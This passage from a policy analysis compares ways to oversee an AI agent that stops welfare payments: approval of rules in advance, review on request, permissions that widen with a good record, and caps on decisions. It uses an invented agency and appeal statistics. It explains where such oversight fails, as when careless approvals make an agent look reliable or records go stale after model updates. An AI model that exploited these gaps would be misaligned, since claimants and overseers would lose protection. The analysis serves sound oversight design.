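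The requirement for rules written in advance excludes software that works out its own criteria from data. An AI agent that reads a landlord's letter and judges how much weight to give it could not make the decision, though an agency could probably use one to prepare the file. Even Canada's visa software might fail the Finnish test. The Canadian department fixes and reviews its rules before using them, but it gets some of them from statistical patterns rather than the statute. De Bellis reports a similar limit in Estonia, which allows automatic tax orders only if a computer can verify every condition for making them.

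Approving the rules is the best way to stop an error that would affect everyone. A lawyer who had to approve the instruction "divide annual income by 26" could have stopped Robodebt in an afternoon, before the first letter went out. But this only works if the agency listens, and Australian government lawyers had already warned against averaging income this way. An agency also has to renew the approval when the law changes, which Australia's employment department failed to do.

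Approving the rules does not catch errors in individual cases, such as a payroll record that belongs to someone else with the same name. Finland deals with such errors through review on request. An agency may refuse an application automatically only if the applicant can request a free review, which a human must decide. The agency need not offer a review if it has granted everything the applicant asked for.

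### Human review on request

The United Kingdom uses the same safeguard more widely and without Finland's restriction to fixed rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which loosened the British version of the GDPR, lets organizations automate most significant decisions, including adverse ones, as long as people can contest them and reach a human. No human has to review a case unless the person affected asks.

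Review on request lets officials spend their time only on disputed cases. De Bellis found that in France, Germany and the Netherlands, people must ask the tax authority to reconsider an automated assessment before they can go to court. In the Netherlands, the authority then looks at the case afresh, and legal scholars there consider this stage important for finding automated errors early.

Unfortunately, few people use it:

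- British claimants had appealed about 9 percent of decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, by mid-2020. Tribunals had overturned about 5 percent of all decisions.
- In Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health coverage to older Americans, patients appealed 11.7 percent of refused requests for treatment in 2023. They won at least partly in 81.7 percent of those appeals, according to KFF, a health research organization.
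- In Michigan, the unemployment agency overturned 43,928 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

The British figure understates people's willingness to appeal, because it includes decisions that gave claimants what they wanted. The success rate in Medicare Advantage suggests that many patients who didn't appeal would have won, though people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The Michigan data come closest to showing how many wrongly treated people appeal. The agency also withdrew about 6,700 fraud findings that people had appealed, so only about 13 percent of the findings it reversed in the two reviews had been appealed. The true share is somewhat higher, because this figure leaves out appeals that judges decided.

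If the invented agency wrongly stops payments to 10,000 claimants, 10 percent of them appeal, and 80 percent of those appeals succeed, the agency corrects 800 errors and leaves 9,200. The 800 are unlikely to be the people who most needed help, because someone who is ill, reads poorly or has just lost their home is less able to write a convincing letter within a month.

An agency can make appeals more useful by continuing to pay people until it decides their cases. In the US food-aid program, SNAP, a household that requests a hearing soon after getting notice of a cut can usually keep its existing benefit until the decision, though it may have to repay the money if it loses. At the invented agency, this would spare the 800 successful claimants six months without income. But if one in twenty of the people whose benefits the agency rightly stops also appeals, the agency would have to pay another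 9,500 people $900 a month for six months, which would cost about $51 million. Deciding the appeals within a month would cut this to about $8.6 million.

### Permissions that widen with a good record

AI developers tend to favor a different approach, in which an agent is given more freedom if it performs well. In May 2026, experts from AI companies, universities and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. According to the resulting guidance on agents, humans can't approve every action when an agent's tasks are long and complex. The guidance recommends requiring human approval at selected points, based on how risky and reversible the action is, and relaxing these requirements if the agent proves reliable.

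The experts are right about approving every action, but per-case authorization doesn't require that. Suppose the benefits agent takes 20 steps on each claim, such as fetching a payroll record or searching for a letter. Approving every step on 1,000,000 claims would mean 20 million approvals a year. Approving only the step that stops someone's payment would mean 200,000. That is still a lot of work, but it is possible, and it doesn't become harder if the agent takes 200 steps to prepare each case instead of 20.

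The same guidance supports this distinction by citing Singapore's own framework for agents, under which organizations should require human approval at significant points, including high-stakes decisions and irreversible actions. Stopping the rent money of someone who may be evicted is arguably both high-stakes and irreversible.

Whether an agency should ever relax the requirement for such decisions depends on what counts as a good record. On the earlier assumptions, a 12-minute review is no longer worthwhile when fewer than about one proposed stop in 200 is wrong. An agency that carefully checked 600 randomly chosen proposals and found no errors could be about 95 percent confident that the agent's error rate was below that level. But if its checkers notice only 40 percent of errors, the same result is consistent with an error rate as high as one in 80. The record has to come from thorough,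 independent checks. If the agency used its officials' ordinary approval rate instead, careless approvals would make the agent look reliable and lead the agency to review fewer of its decisions.

An agent's record also goes out of date when the supplier replaces the underlying model, the legislature changes the earnings limit, or employers start reporting wages in a new format. Past results are then a much weaker guide to the agent's error rate, so the agency would have to restore the approval requirement until it had tested the agent again. None of the government schemes described here yet lets an agent gain the power to make adverse decisions through its record.

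### Caps on the number of decisions

A legislature could also let an agent make a fixed number of adverse decisions alone before it needs a person's renewed approval to continue. With a cap of 5,000, the invented agency would need 40 approvals a year for its 200,000 stops. Before each approval, officials could examine 100 of the latest stops.

This cap would do little about an ordinary error rate of 5 percent, since about 250 people in each group of 5,000 would still wrongly lose their payments. It would help by limiting the damage from a sudden failure. If a software update raised the error rate to 30 percent, an agent without a cap could wrongly stop about 5,000 payments in a month. With the cap, it could wrongly stop at most about 1,500 before officials examined a sample, where they would expect to find 30 errors instead of the usual five. Robodebt, which started about 20,000 investigations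 a week, would have needed a new approval every couple of days.

A daily limit, such as the 500 stops mentioned earlier, is a weaker safeguard. It slows a faulty agent down, but the agent could still stop 182,500 payments in a year without anyone having to review them.

No government appears to cap automated adverse decisions in this way, but Britain once used a cap for a related purpose. Regulations made in 2019 let the government move at most 10,000 people from older benefits to Universal Credit in a pilot, and people who missed the deadline to claim the new benefit could lose the old one. Moving more people required new regulations. The pilot stopped early in the pandemic, long before it reached the limit, and in 2022 ministers made new regulations that removed the cap. A cap therefore does little to restrain officials who can lift it themselves. If the official who approved the agent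 also approves each new group of 5,000, the fortieth approval will probably get less attention than the first.

### The options at the invented agency

The table applies these rules to the agency's 10,000 wrong proposals. Under the first three rules, officials spend 12 minutes on each file and catch 40 percent of the errors they see. Under the others, they spend an hour on each file. The figures are based on the assumptions that officials find every error in a sample they examine carefully, and that the riskiest fifth of the proposed stops contains half of the wrong ones.

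| Rule | Files opened | Officials needed | Wrong stops prevented or corrected | Wrong stops left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every claim | 1,000,000 | 143 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Review every proposed stop | 200,000 | 29 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Review the riskiest fifth of stops | 40,000 | 6 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Review a random sample of stops | 2,000 | 2 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Review on request | 10,500 | 8 | 800 | 9,200 |
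| Cap of 5,000, with 100 files checked each time | 4,000 | 3 | 200 | 9,800 |

Reviewing every claim takes 114 more officials than reviewing only the proposed stops but prevents no additional wrongful stops. The extra 800,000 files belong to people whose payments continue, so officials would find only overpayments and, if the agency also makes them, underpayments. This is the best argument for limiting per-case authorization to adverse decisions.

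If the assumption about where the errors are is correct, selection by risk appears to make the best use of staff. It prevents half as many wrongful stops as reviewing every stop, and it needs only about a fifth as many officials. But an agency that could predict its agent's mistakes that well would probably have corrected many of them already. If the selection were no better than chance, the same six officials would prevent only 800 wrongful stops.

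The agency could also keep all 29 officials and have them spend an hour on each of the 40,000 riskiest files. If the extra time doubled their catch rate to 80 percent, they would prevent 4,000 wrongful stops, as many as by reading every file for 12 minutes. Concentrating on the risky files would then prevent more wrongful stops only if those files contained more than half of the errors. The other 160,000 people would lose their payments without anyone having considered their cases, which matters to those who want an official to answer for each decision.

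The table omits rule approval and widening permissions because their effect depends on what the approvers find. A Finnish-style approval could prevent 3,000 wrongful stops without anyone reading a claimant's file if it revealed the fault with back pay, but it might prevent none if the errors came from misread documents and mistaken identities.

An agency can also combine review before a payment stops with a right of appeal afterwards. If officials reviewed every proposed stop and a tenth of the remaining 6,000 wrongly treated claimants appealed, with the same success rate, another 480 people would get their money back. That would still leave 5,520 people without a benefit they were entitled to. Raising the officials' catch rate from 40 to 50 percent would help 1,000 people, more than adding the right of appeal would.
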